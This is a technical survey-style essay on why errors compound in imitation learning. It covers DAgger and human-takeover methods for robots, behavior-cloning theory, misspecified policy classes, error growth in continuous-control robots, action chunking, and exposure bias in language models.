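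Li and Zhang also combine recordings with queries in WARM-STAGGER, which discards every policy that contradicts the recordings and then queries the expert about the rest. They illustrate the benefit with a walk along a cliff, where one wrong step on the edge is fatal. Sometimes the expert moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area that the learner can leave only if it knows how. The expert never enters the rest area, so a policy cloned from the recordings gets trapped there. A learner that relies on queries alone keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned much about the edge. WARM-STAGGER learns about the edge from the recordings and then learns the way out of the rest area from a few queries.

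In the control tasks, combining recorded and interactive labels worked better than using either alone when interactive labels cost twice as much as recorded ones, given a suitable split of the budget. The theory assumes discrete actions and a deterministic expert that the model can represent. It also treats running the learner as free, though on a real robot, running an untrained policy can be the largest expense.

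### Letting the human take over

DAgger's analysis assumes the expert can give the right action for any state. People are worse at this than planning programs. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues explain that drivers rely on feeling how the car responds, which they can't do when their steering has no effect. If control switches randomly between the driver and the learner, as it does when β is between 0 and 1, the steering seems to lag and the driver overcorrects. Pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting in the same way.

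In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and hands back control. Only the human's actions during these recoveries go into the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 meters, both in simulation and with a real car driving among simulated obstacles. Every method started with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, measured by collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the expert's share of control fell from 85% to 44%. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled the labels, but did not test this directly.

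Takeovers weaken the link to DAgger's proof, which needs labels from the states the learner visits when left alone. A human who steps in early keeps the learner out of the worst of those states, and the recorded states come from the human's own driving. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Liu and colleagues say earlier takeover methods had no theoretical guarantee, while Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, hold that DAgger's bound carries over.

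Takeovers also come late, because people need time to react. Kobayashi (2026) argues that the delay and the sudden change of command can topple a robot that has to keep its balance. *CubeDAgger* blends the human's action with proposals from several copies of the policy instead of switching between human and policy. A four-legged robot trained this way learned to scoop up balls with a net after 30 minutes of interaction.

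Imitating a takeover is also a poor idea if the human reacts badly. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a crash has shown the policy how to brake hard, when it should have learned to avoid the situation. RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses the decision to intervene as a reward signal. The action just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0, and reinforcement learning then looks for behavior that avoids takeovers. The table gives scores for a simulated two-legged walker, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

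| Score of the intervening expert | DAgger | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 58 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| About 70 | 20 | 45 | 100 | 76 |
| About 20 | 12 | 12 | 103 | 19 |

RLIF outperforms a weak expert because its simulated experts could be much better at timing corrections than at making them. The corrections came from a policy of the stated quality, but a separately trained value function decided when to step in. With random timing and a weak expert, RLIF's advantage almost disappears. The method therefore suits people who can recognize a mistake but can't fix it well. Trials with a human operator suggest that this is realistic. A robot arm learned to insert a tightly fitting peg with 100% success within six rounds, or 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds.

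### Corrections in robot laboratories

By 2026, many robotics groups were using takeovers to improve large pretrained policies. *Recova* (2026) reports that DAgger-style fine-tuning raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5% on tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box. As the robot learned to draw a mahjong tile, the operator took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which studies clothes folding, proposes using the decline in takeovers to decide whether more corrections are worth collecting.

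In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), two rounds of corrections raised average progress on folding a box and hanging up a jacket from 7% to 51% and then 80%. After each round, the robot got further into the task and met new failures for the operator to correct. Training on complete corrected runs worked better than using the takeovers alone, which reached 70%. A few corrections can produce a large gain, but the effect varies by task. *FlowDAgger* (2026), which keeps the original model frozen and adjusts how it is used, raised success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80% with ten corrected episodes, while twenty episodes raised success at plug insertion only from 60% to 72%.

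*DreamVLA* (2026) tested whether these gains come simply from having more data, using a simulated humanoid. A policy trained on 200 recorded trajectories succeeded in 0%, 51%, 59% and 0% of trials on four tasks. After three DAgger rounds, which brought the total to 800 trajectories, the success rates were 54%, 60%, 69% and 18%. With 800 trajectories from the expert alone, they were 0%, 54%, 57% and 0%. On the two tasks where the first policy always failed, only data from the learner's own path raised the success rate.

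Other groups had poor results. In *BEE* (2026), imitating an operator's corrections lowered a real robot's success rate from 90.0% to 63.3%. In *DexHiL* (2026), a version of DAgger grasped a plush toy in 20% of trials (4 of 20) after three rounds, while training on ordinary recordings reached 35%. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), fine-tuning on takeovers improved success by 40% in the simulated situations that the human had corrected, but the gain did not carry over to new starting positions. All three groups proposed rival methods and used DAgger as a baseline, so they had less reason to make it perform as well as possible. Still, the drop in *BEE* suggests that a policy that already works well can get worse by copying an operator who handles the robot less smoothly.

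*π∗0.6* (2025) uses imitation of human takeovers to correct a robot's larger mistakes, and reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts to refine the details. This combination roughly halved the number of failures in making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and more than doubled throughput on some of the harder tasks. People still had to judge the results, step in and reset the scene after each attempt.

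## When can copying alone avoid the growth?

Expert corrections cost time, and some experts can't give them at all, so it matters whether recordings alone can be enough. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that they can be, under three conditions. The learner trains with the logarithmic loss, its class of policies Π contains the expert's policy (the class is realizable), and the same parameters choose the action at every time step. If the expert is deterministic, the learner's expected total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most about

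R·log|Π|/n,

where R is the most reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of demonstrations. The horizon T enters only through R. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as in DAgger's guarantee. If only the final outcome earns a reward, of at most 1, the shortfall does not depend on the horizon at all.

The logarithmic loss for each recorded action is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to that action. Probabilities multiply along a run, so their logarithms add. The policy with the lowest total loss is therefore the one that makes the complete recorded runs most probable.

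### Counting runs instead of steps

The argument is simplest when every policy in the class is deterministic. The expert's own policy fits the recordings perfectly, so training discards any policy that contradicts even one recorded action. A policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in a share q of the expert's runs matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^n, or roughly e^(−qn). Even with |Π| candidates, it is unlikely that any policy with q much above log|Π|/n remains. The learner therefore copies the expert from start to finish in all but a share of about log|Π|/n of runs, and it loses at most R in each of the others.

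That share is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because the two visit the same states until they first disagree, as in the proof of the T²ε theorem. Foster and colleagues consider this perhaps the most critical step of their proof, because it lets the error rate carry over from the expert's runs to the learner's without an extra factor of T.

Suppose log|Π| = 20 (about 485 million policies), n = 10,000 and T = R = 1,000. If we ignore constants, the learner departs from the expert in 0.2% of runs and loses about 2 out of a possible 1,000. With the theorem's constants and 95% confidence, the upper limit on the loss is about 19.

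The older argument gives a bound of 2,000, which is more than the maximum possible loss in a run. It first limits the per-step error ε to about log|Π|/n, or 0.002, and then multiplies by RT. The first step is tight when a run with one mistake has mistakes throughout, and the second is tight when each bad run contains a single ruinous mistake. No learner fits both descriptions, so combining the two steps counts the factor of T twice.

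### Why the quadratic results still hold

The T²ε theorem still holds for any given ε. If 0.2% of 1,000-step runs contain one mistake and the rest contain none, then ε is 0.000002 and T²ε is 2, which matches the new bound. The new result changes how small an ε we can expect from n demonstrations. A learner with a 0.001 chance of error at every step, like those in the earlier track example, departs from the expert in 63% of 1,000-step runs. In a realizable class of 485 million policies, a few dozen demonstrations would normally rule out such a learner.

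The quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues also still holds, because it concerns experts who may follow a different rule at each time step. In a world with 29 states and two actions, there are 2^29 possible rules if the expert uses a single rule for the whole run, so log|Π| is about 20. If the expert can use a separate rule for each of 1,000 steps, log|Π| is about 20,000, and R·log|Π|/n is 2,000 again.

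In the worst-case world, the expert meets a fresh random state at every step, and the extra factor arises because each demonstration provides little information about the expert's rule. If the rule can change at every step, n demonstrations provide only n observations of the rule for each step. If one rule applies throughout, the learner can use all nT observations to learn it. Unseen states are then about T times rarer, which removes one factor of T. Foster and colleagues note that virtually all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps, so the linear rate is the relevant one for most networks, provided the policy class contains the expert's policy.

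In general, no learner can improve on a shortfall proportional to T/n, even if it can query the expert. Foster and colleagues proved this using a problem with only two states, two actions, two candidate policies and a recovery cost of 1. Queries still help when each step has its own policy, since the recovery cost then replaces R in the bound. They can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one constructed task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but a simple second action repairs any mistake. A learner with only recordings has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair.

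A learner that knows where each action leads, for example from an accurate simulator, can beat the quadratic rate even without shared parameters. Rajaraman and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this, MIMIC-MD, which splits the demonstrations in half. In every state that appears in the first half, it copies the expert exactly. In other states, it chooses actions so that its runs that leave the first-half states roughly match such runs in the second half in how often they visit each state and take each action there. Its shortfall is at most about |S|T^1.5/n, where |S| is the number of states, T is the number of steps and n is the number of demonstrations. With 29 states, 1,000 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, that is about 92, compared with 2,900 for |S|T²/n.

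In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved that the exponent of 1.5 is the best possible in general. To beat the quadratic rate, a learner has to recover from its mistakes, which requires knowing what each action does. They also found that knowing the expert is optimal can help. In worlds with three states and a reward only at the end, this knowledge makes the shortfall shrink as 1/n regardless of the horizon. A learner that doesn't know where actions lead gets no such gain in the worst case.

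### What the experiments showed

Foster and colleagues trained imitators with the same network architecture as their experts, so the class was realizable by design. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in two of the tasks, Walker2d (a simulated two-legged walker) and Beamrider (an Atari shooting game). They rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average total at 1, so a flat result corresponds to linear growth in the original units.

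With the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitator's shortfall in Walker2d was largely independent of the horizon. In Beamrider it fell slightly as runs got longer. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because longer demonstrations contain more data, since a 500-step run has ten times as many recorded actions as a 50-step run.

The results for text were less favorable. A small language model learned to close strings of brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew with the length of the completion. Foster and colleagues argue that longer strings require a more complex expert and therefore a larger class of policies. They measured complexity roughly, by the size of the expert network's weights, which grew with length. In a simple driving game, both the complexity and the shortfall rose only slightly. These results fit their explanation, but the evidence is indirect because compounding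 errors could also increase the shortfall on longer strings.

Walker2d's actions are continuous, so a copy almost never matches the expert exactly and the theorem for deterministic experts gives no useful guarantee. Rounding the actions to a finite list does not fully solve this. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) points out that rounding adds an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

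### Experts who vary their actions

A single recorded action can rule out a policy when the expert is deterministic. If the expert sometimes goes left and sometimes right, the learner has to estimate how often it does each, and telling 50% from 51% takes many observations. The worst-case shortfall is then about R·√(log|Π|/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the earlier example, this is about 45 instead of 2.

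If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, doubling the horizon requires four times as many demonstrations from a stochastic expert to keep the same shortfall, but only twice as many from a deterministic one. Foster and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this in the worst case, even if it queries the expert and uses shared parameters.

The growth is slower if no single action can change the expected total reward much. Let v be the largest such change. The shortfall is then at most about v·√(T·log|Π|/n) + T·log|Π|/n. With v = 1, this bound is 1.4 + 2, or about 3.4, so even a randomizing expert is fairly easy to copy when mistakes can be corrected with little loss of reward.

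### When the model cannot represent the expert

Realizability is a strong assumption, and Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give several reasons why it often fails. A human driver at a junction can read hand gestures that a car's software can't recognize. A humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies. Even two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing faults.

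An invented example shows how a misspecified class can bring back the dependence on T. Suppose an expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner can choose between only two policies. Policy A always matches the expert except in fog, which affects one run in 1,000. In fog, Policy A gives the expert's action a probability of 0.1 at every step. Policy B gives the expert's first action a probability of 0.5 and always matches the expert after that, but a wrong first action ruins the run.

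| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that go wrong | 0.1% | 50% |
| Average log loss per run, T = 100 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Average log loss per run, T = 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Average mistakes per run on the expert's states, T = 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Training selects A for runs of 100 steps but B for runs of 1,000, even with unlimited data. A foggy run is lost after a few steps, but the loss adds a penalty for every later step. Counting mistakes instead of using the logarithmic loss leads to the same choice.

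*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect for imitation learning in general, including language models, which learn to predict the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. The paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible runs, where p and q are the run's probabilities under the two policies. It is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies with no runs in common. The squared distance from the expert is about 0.002 for policy A and 0.59 for policy B.

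They ask how many times larger the learned policy's squared distance is than that of the best policy in the class, once sampling error has vanished. With the logarithmic loss, this factor can grow in proportion to T, and it is unbounded if some policy gives zero probability to an action that the expert takes. The shortfall is at most about R times the unsquared distance. If the best policy's squared distance is 0.00001, its shortfall is therefore at most about 0.3% of R. If the factor is 1,000, the upper bound for the learned policy is about 10% of R.

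The demonstrations contain the information needed to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, keeps the factor constant. It compares each policy with every other policy by the probabilities they assign to complete runs, and it caps the influence of any single run. In the example it would pick policy A, because a foggy run counts against A only once, however long it lasts. But the method requires finding the policy that does best in its least favorable comparison, which is impractical for large policy classes.

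Practical changes to the logarithmic loss can bring the factor down to roughly T. Rohatgi and colleagues found that any method that minimizes a sum of separate losses for each step has a factor of at least order T on some task, even with unlimited data. This limit also applies to some interactive methods, including forward training. However, the best policy's squared distance in the proof's task is only 2^(−T), so multiplying it by 1,000 would have no practical effect. The lower bound for the ordinary logarithmic loss does not depend on such tiny errors and is more relevant to real systems.

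More sophisticated algorithms are also limited. Rohatgi and colleagues studied simple sequence models in which fixed features determine the probability of each token. If it is hard to find a hidden odd-or-even rule from noisy examples, as cryptographers commonly assume, then no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant, or even make it grow more slowly than every positive power of T. A factor such as √T remains possible. For sequences of two symbols, learning K steps at a time reduces the factor to about T/K, but the computation and data required grow steeply with K.

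*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) shows that the growth also depends on how we measure error. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between complete runs, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of a run's probability under the expert to its probability under the learner. By this measure, the factor does not grow with T. The logarithmic loss estimates this divergence up to a constant, so with enough data, training selects the best policy by that measure. In the example, the divergence is 2.3 for A and 0.69 for B, so B counts as the better policy even though it fails in half of its runs. The error from limited data still grows at least in proportion to T under this measure, even with shared parameters.

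Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a misspecified learner has to interact with its environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes hurt its performance. The ρ-estimator's success from recordings alone doesn't contradict this, because the two results use different standards of comparison. The ρ-estimator's guarantee is useful only if some available policy produces runs much like the expert's. For example, if the expert crosses on a tightrope and the learner can't, the learner's best option may be a route that appears in none of the recordings.

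Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study a form of inverse reinforcement learning. One part of the algorithm learns a reward that separates the expert's behavior from the learner's, and another improves the learner on that reward by trial and error. Starting the trials from states in the demonstrations greatly reduces exploration. But a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point may be unable to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that the method still avoids quadratic growth if the learner's class of policies always contains good enough improvements in the expert's states. In simulated control tasks, performance improved when trials also started from states that a policy within the learner's abilities could reach.

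### Copying, the loss or the model class

Foster and colleagues' results show that drift is not inherent in copying, but they give less support to the idea that the choice of loss is the deciding factor. For a deterministic expert in a realizable class of deterministic policies, they proved that counting mistakes achieves the same rate as the logarithmic loss. Squared error also worked about as well as the logarithmic loss in Walker2d and the driving game. They report an advantage for the logarithmic loss when training stops short of the minimum, where the additional drop in performance is R times the remaining error instead of RT times. But they sum the remaining error over the run for the logarithmic loss and average it over steps for mistake counting, so much of this difference comes from the units.

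The logarithmic loss has clearer advantages in practice. It can handle experts who vary their actions, and its value on held-out data tracked the reward closely in Walker2d. With squared error, policies with similar validation losses could earn quite different rewards.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that too small a model class can cause drift that no amount of data removes, but they do not measure how often this happens in real systems. *Physical AI* recommends checking data coverage, the length of the history or action sequence, and training choices before blaming supervised learning itself.

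But a model class that is too small can't explain every failure. In Park and Levine's simulator, a policy that sees only the current state can't represent an expert who follows a hidden plan. Yet adding history to the input, which should have made the plan easier to infer, lowered performance even with unlimited demonstrations. Imperfect training or the difficulty of copying continuous actions may explain the rest of the failure.

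## Why are robots with continuous actions a harder case?

A robot's motor commands are real numbers, so a copy almost never matches its expert exactly, even when its errors are too small to matter. The probability of a mismatch, which the earlier theorems rely on, is therefore useless as a measure. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which the expert's action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. From n exact examples, a learner can reduce its error to about 1/n, but the probability of a mismatch can still be 1 however large n is.

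A useful theory therefore has to measure the size of each error and ask whether the robot's later motion shrinks or magnifies it.

### Exponential growth on a stable robot

In an exponentially stable system, the effect of any disturbance dies away at a steady rate. Suppose two copies of a robot start slightly apart and receive slightly different commands. After t steps, the gap between them is at most

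Cρ^t × (starting gap) + the sum over steps k = 1 to t of Cρ^(t−k) × (difference in commands at step k),

where C is at least 1 and ρ is between 0 and 1. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a push of one centimeter leaves a gap of at most 0.35 centimeters after ten steps. Commands that are always off by 0.001 never move the robot more than 0.01 from its proper path.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that copying can fail badly even when the robot is stable in this sense, both when it follows preset commands and when the expert controls it. In their tasks, a learner can reach a small error e on the expert's states. But for any method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, there is a task on which letting the policy control the robot for T steps gives an error of at least about 1.05^T × e, up to a cap. That is about 132 times e for T = 100 and about 17,000 times e for T = 200. If e shrinks as 1/n,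 where n is the number of demonstrations, offsetting 100 extra steps takes about 132 times as many demonstrations.

The theorem covers every way of learning from recordings alone, including reinforcement learning on recorded data. Adding random noise to the policy's actions doesn't help if the noise is the same in every state. But the theorem applies only if the learning algorithm has no information about how the robot responds to commands. With that information, the algorithm could be restricted to policies that keep the robot stable.

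### Two robots with identical recordings

The proof uses two robots that the recordings cannot tell apart. Each has a state of two numbers, x and y, and receives two commands, u and v. With the construction's free parameter set to 1/4, the rules are:

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.25x + 0.375y + u | −0.9375x + 0.375y + u |
| Next y | −0.375x + 0.5y + v | 0.5y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.25x − 0.375y | 0.9375x − 0.375y |
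| Expert's v | 0.375x | 0 |

Each robot settles at x = y = 0 if it receives no commands, and its expert also brings it to rest there. In the recordings of this motion, x is always 0. With x at 0, both experts choose u = −0.375y and v = 0, and y halves at every step, so the recordings are identical.

A learner can copy the response to y, but it has to guess how u should respond to x. If it chooses u = ax − 0.375y, each step multiplies x by 1.25 + a on robot 1 and by a − 0.9375 on robot 2. For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.25 and −0.25 on robot 1, but between −0.0625 and 1.9375 on robot 2, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.156, lets an error in x grow by 9% per step on either robot, which compounds to 88-fold over 50 steps. Ignoring x (a = 0) fails on robot 1 because the copied response to y cancels the link between x and y that kept the robot stable.

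The first error in x comes from a separate part of the task. Half of the runs start in a region where the expert's first command exactly cancels a complicated unknown function and brings the robot to rest. The learner can only estimate this function, so its first command leaves x slightly different from 0, and the error then grows.

Smoothness matters because any smooth policy behaves near the resting point as if it had a single fixed value of a. A policy that alternated between the two experts' responses to x at each step would bring x to 0 within two steps on either robot. Simchowitz and colleagues show that policies can also avoid this limitation by randomizing in a way that depends on the state, or by changing very abruptly from one state to the next.

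### Unstable robots and better data

None of these tricks works in general if the robot is unstable without feedback, as when it has to keep its balance. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for every policy learned from recordings alone, even one with a memory, the error can then grow as fast as 2^T over T steps, up to a cap. That is about a thousandfold in ten steps. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for T = 100.

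Demonstrations that spread smoothly over a region around the expert's path can prevent this. The error of plain cloning then grows only in proportion to T, apart from a term for the thinly covered edges of the region. This holds even for an unstable robot, if the expert stabilizes it and both policies are smooth. A learner that is accurate everywhere in a narrow tube around the expert's path stays in the tube, because the corrections it copies from the expert shrink its deviations. In the two-robot example, such data would include states where x is not 0, which would reveal which robot the learner controls.

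### The simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on a four-dimensional version of robot 1, using 8,192 demonstrations, and tested them on runs of up to 32 steps. Policies cloned with squared error built up large errors. As training continued, their validation loss fell while their error on the test runs rose.

Diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random numbers in several steps, did better. Roboticists usually choose them because they can represent an expert who does a task in several ways, but the expert here used only one. Policies that executed chunks of 4 or 8 actions without observing the state in between did better still, and their errors did not grow exponentially.

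Sending random commands, or none at all, caused larger errors than the learned policies at first but smaller errors than any of them by the end. The errors therefore grew because of the learned feedback, not the robot itself. However, the task was designed to make smooth policies fail, so the simulation doesn't show how often real robots face this problem.

### Widening the demonstrations

Pomerleau shifted ALVINN's camera images to add variety to the training data without more work from the driver. This method depended on simple geometry to calculate the corrected steering angle for each image, and there is no such formula for a robot reaching past bottles in a cupboard.

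*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead adds random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the expert has to bring it back, so the recordings include recoveries. DART trains a first policy, measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's, and adjusts the noise to resemble those errors.

In one test, a robot had to push objects aside to reach a mustard bottle. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more with DART and 30 more with plain cloning. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials with DART and 49% with plain cloning. Doubling DART's noise setting lowered success to 72%, perhaps because people found the robot harder to control. In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART performed as well as DAgger. In the hardest task, which used a humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only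 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that even unshaped noise can prevent errors from growing exponentially, without any feedback from the learner's own runs. Their error bound grows only in proportion to T and covers robots that are unstable without feedback, as long as the expert stabilizes them and the motion and policies are smooth. The noise, like a learner's errors, affects the robot through its commands. It therefore moves the robot most in the directions where errors would grow fastest, so the recordings contain the most corrections in those directions.

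The recordings must store the action the expert intended, not the noisy one the robot executed. In a simulated running task, training on the noisy actions ruined the policy. Some runs should also be free of noise, because noisy runs drift from the path the learner is meant to follow. With both precautions, unshaped noise did about as well as DAgger and DART on the running task and could do better than both on a humanoid.

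Laskey and colleagues had found that unshaped noise worked poorly. Their result may differ from Zhang and colleagues' because they used more noise. They added it to every demonstration but the first, and per command it was more than twice as strong as the strongest noise that Zhang and colleagues reported for the running task.

### Committing to several actions

Action chunking means predicting a sequence of actions and executing several of them before observing again. This can reduce errors in a stable robot, even though the robot can't react during the chunk. The policy makes no new decisions that could magnify a deviation, and the robot's own stability shrinks it. Suppose each new decision can magnify a deviation fivefold, and the robot's stability shrinks deviations by 20% per step. After eight steps, only 17% of the magnified deviation is left, so a decision and the chunk that follows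 multiply the original deviation by about 0.84, and errors shrink from one chunk to the next.

Building on this idea, Zhang and colleagues proved that the total error in use is at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon, if the robot is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough. The policies must also come from a class that would stabilize some plausible, though not necessarily accurate, model of the robot. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action doesn't give this protection.

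Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. On a simulated tool-hanging task with this kind of control, executing somewhat longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. On the running task, which lacks such a controller, chunking badly hurt performance.

Stability also matters when actions are rounded to a finite list. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the motion is stable and the rounded policy is smooth. A policy is smooth if it gives similar probabilities over actions in similar states. Dividing each command's range into equal bins limits the rounding error everywhere. A learned list of typical actions may be accurate on the expert's data but break the smoothness condition,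 which can lead to large losses.

### Is error growth the reason chunking works?

Roboticists often say that chunking works because it reduces compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that it mainly makes up for the policy's short memory. Human experts pause, follow plans and remember what they have tried. The last two camera images don't show how long the robot has been pausing, so a policy that receives only those images may pause forever. Executing a long chunk gets the robot past the pause, because the chunk includes the actions that come after it.

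In Zeng and colleagues' main simulated task, a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a tabletop. The policies received two images, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new images. The researchers wrote one scripted expert that used only the information available to the policies, and a second with added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements. Policies that copied the first expert did best executing one action at a time, while those that copied the second expert or a human did best executing an intermediate number. In three other tasks, executing one action at a time also became best when demonstrations from a memoryless expert replaced the human ones.

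They then used HG-DAgger to test the usual explanation, that executing long chunks works by limiting compounding errors. If so, corrections on the learner's own path should help most when chunks are short, and the best chunk length should fall. Starting from 200 demonstrations, they ran three rounds of 40 corrections each, separately for each chunk length (1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 actions). The best length did not noticeably change for policies copying the expert with hidden plans, and it fell only slightly for those copying the memoryless expert. The corrections fixed missed insertions, but they did not stop a policy that had lost track of its progress from realigning endlessly.

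This test is less decisive than it looks. The corrections for the first group came from an expert with the same hidden habits, so they could not remove the ambiguity. The second group already did best with short chunks, which left little room for a shift toward even shorter ones.

The experiments on memory are stronger evidence. With 200 human demonstrations, the best chunk length was 6 actions for policies that saw 2 images, but only 1 or 2 actions for policies that saw 16 or 20 images. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the best long-memory policies used chunks of fewer than 4 actions and succeeded in 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy. On two real-robot tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding paper into a small bag, increasing the memory from 2 images to 8 lowered the best chunk length from 8 actions to 2 and raised the success rate. Park and Levine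 had found that history made policies worse, so the network's design may matter. Zeng and colleagues used separate encoders for recent and older images in the table-leg and real-robot tasks.

Compounding errors still mattered when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even policies copying the memoryless expert did best with chunks of 4. Zeng and colleagues suggest this may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw a benefit from chunking on the tool-hanging task, where the expert had no hidden memory but the learner had at most 100 demonstrations. Chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially where they otherwise would, but in these manipulation tasks, with a few hundred demonstrations, the shortage of memory mattered more.

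### Choosing an optimizer for performance in use

The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, also affects how errors grow. Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* that errors barely raise validation loss when they lie in directions in which the expert's states rarely vary. These errors can still grow quickly once the policy acts for itself. They construct two linear policies, and the one with far lower validation loss has far higher error on the states it reaches when acting.

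Their method, DoPr, rescales each layer's update to compensate for how much the layer's inputs vary in each direction, so the network also learns the directions that vary little. A standard optimizer such as Adam then applies the update. On tool hanging and a longer transport task, DoPr raised the best success rate with both standard optimizers tested, although the training loss was no better. It also raised the reward on a simulated humanoid with all four optimizers tested. A team that chose by training loss alone could therefore end up with the worse robot. But no optimizer can recover a direction that is missing from the demonstrations altogether, like x in the two-robot example.

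## Do language models drift as they read their own output?

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In imitation learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. During pretraining the state is text that people wrote, but in use more and more of it is the model's own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They worry that one odd token will lead to text unlike the training data, where further odd tokens are more likely.

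Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy in 2015. It replaces some recorded words in the model's training input with words the model generated, and does so more often as training goes on. The target is still the next word of the recorded text. Suppose the recorded sentence is "She was born in Paris, France" and the model generates "London" instead of "Paris." Scheduled sampling then trains the model to write "France" after "London." With DAgger, an expert would instead supply the word that should come after "London."

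In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested how much harm the mismatch does. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles, gave it openings of 20 to 60 words and scored the text it wrote next. If exposure bias were serious, the model would do much better after a real opening than after one it had written itself, and the gap would widen with the length of the opening. On five standard measures of quality and diversity, the score after a real opening was between 0.998 and 1.008 times the score after the model's own. Only one measure showed any sign of this ratio rising with length. Shuffling the words of the opening did more harm, but even then the model soon returned to fairly good text, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

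These measures mostly track resemblance to Wikipedia, so a fluent but false continuation can score well. The experiment shows that style recovers, but it provides less evidence about tasks in which each step has one right answer.

### LeCun's argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, turned the worry into a formula, which LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, repeated in a lecture at Harvard. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

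(1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.001, this probability is 0.37 for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that models writing this way are "doomed" without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still held this view in September 2025.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: errors are independent, e is the same for every token, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). But the argument needs only the other two assumptions. If e is the chance of leaving the correct answers at a given token when all the text so far is correct, the formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability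 without independence.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the constant e. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and argue that errors on the rest become rare as context builds up. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are always right. The answer is correct with probability 0.40. What happens at 10,000 tokens depends on how many key tokens there are:

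| Key tokens in a 10,000-token answer | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|
| 90 (no growth) | 0.40 |
| 285 (growth with the square root of length) | 0.06 |
| 900 (growth in proportion to length) | 0.0001 |

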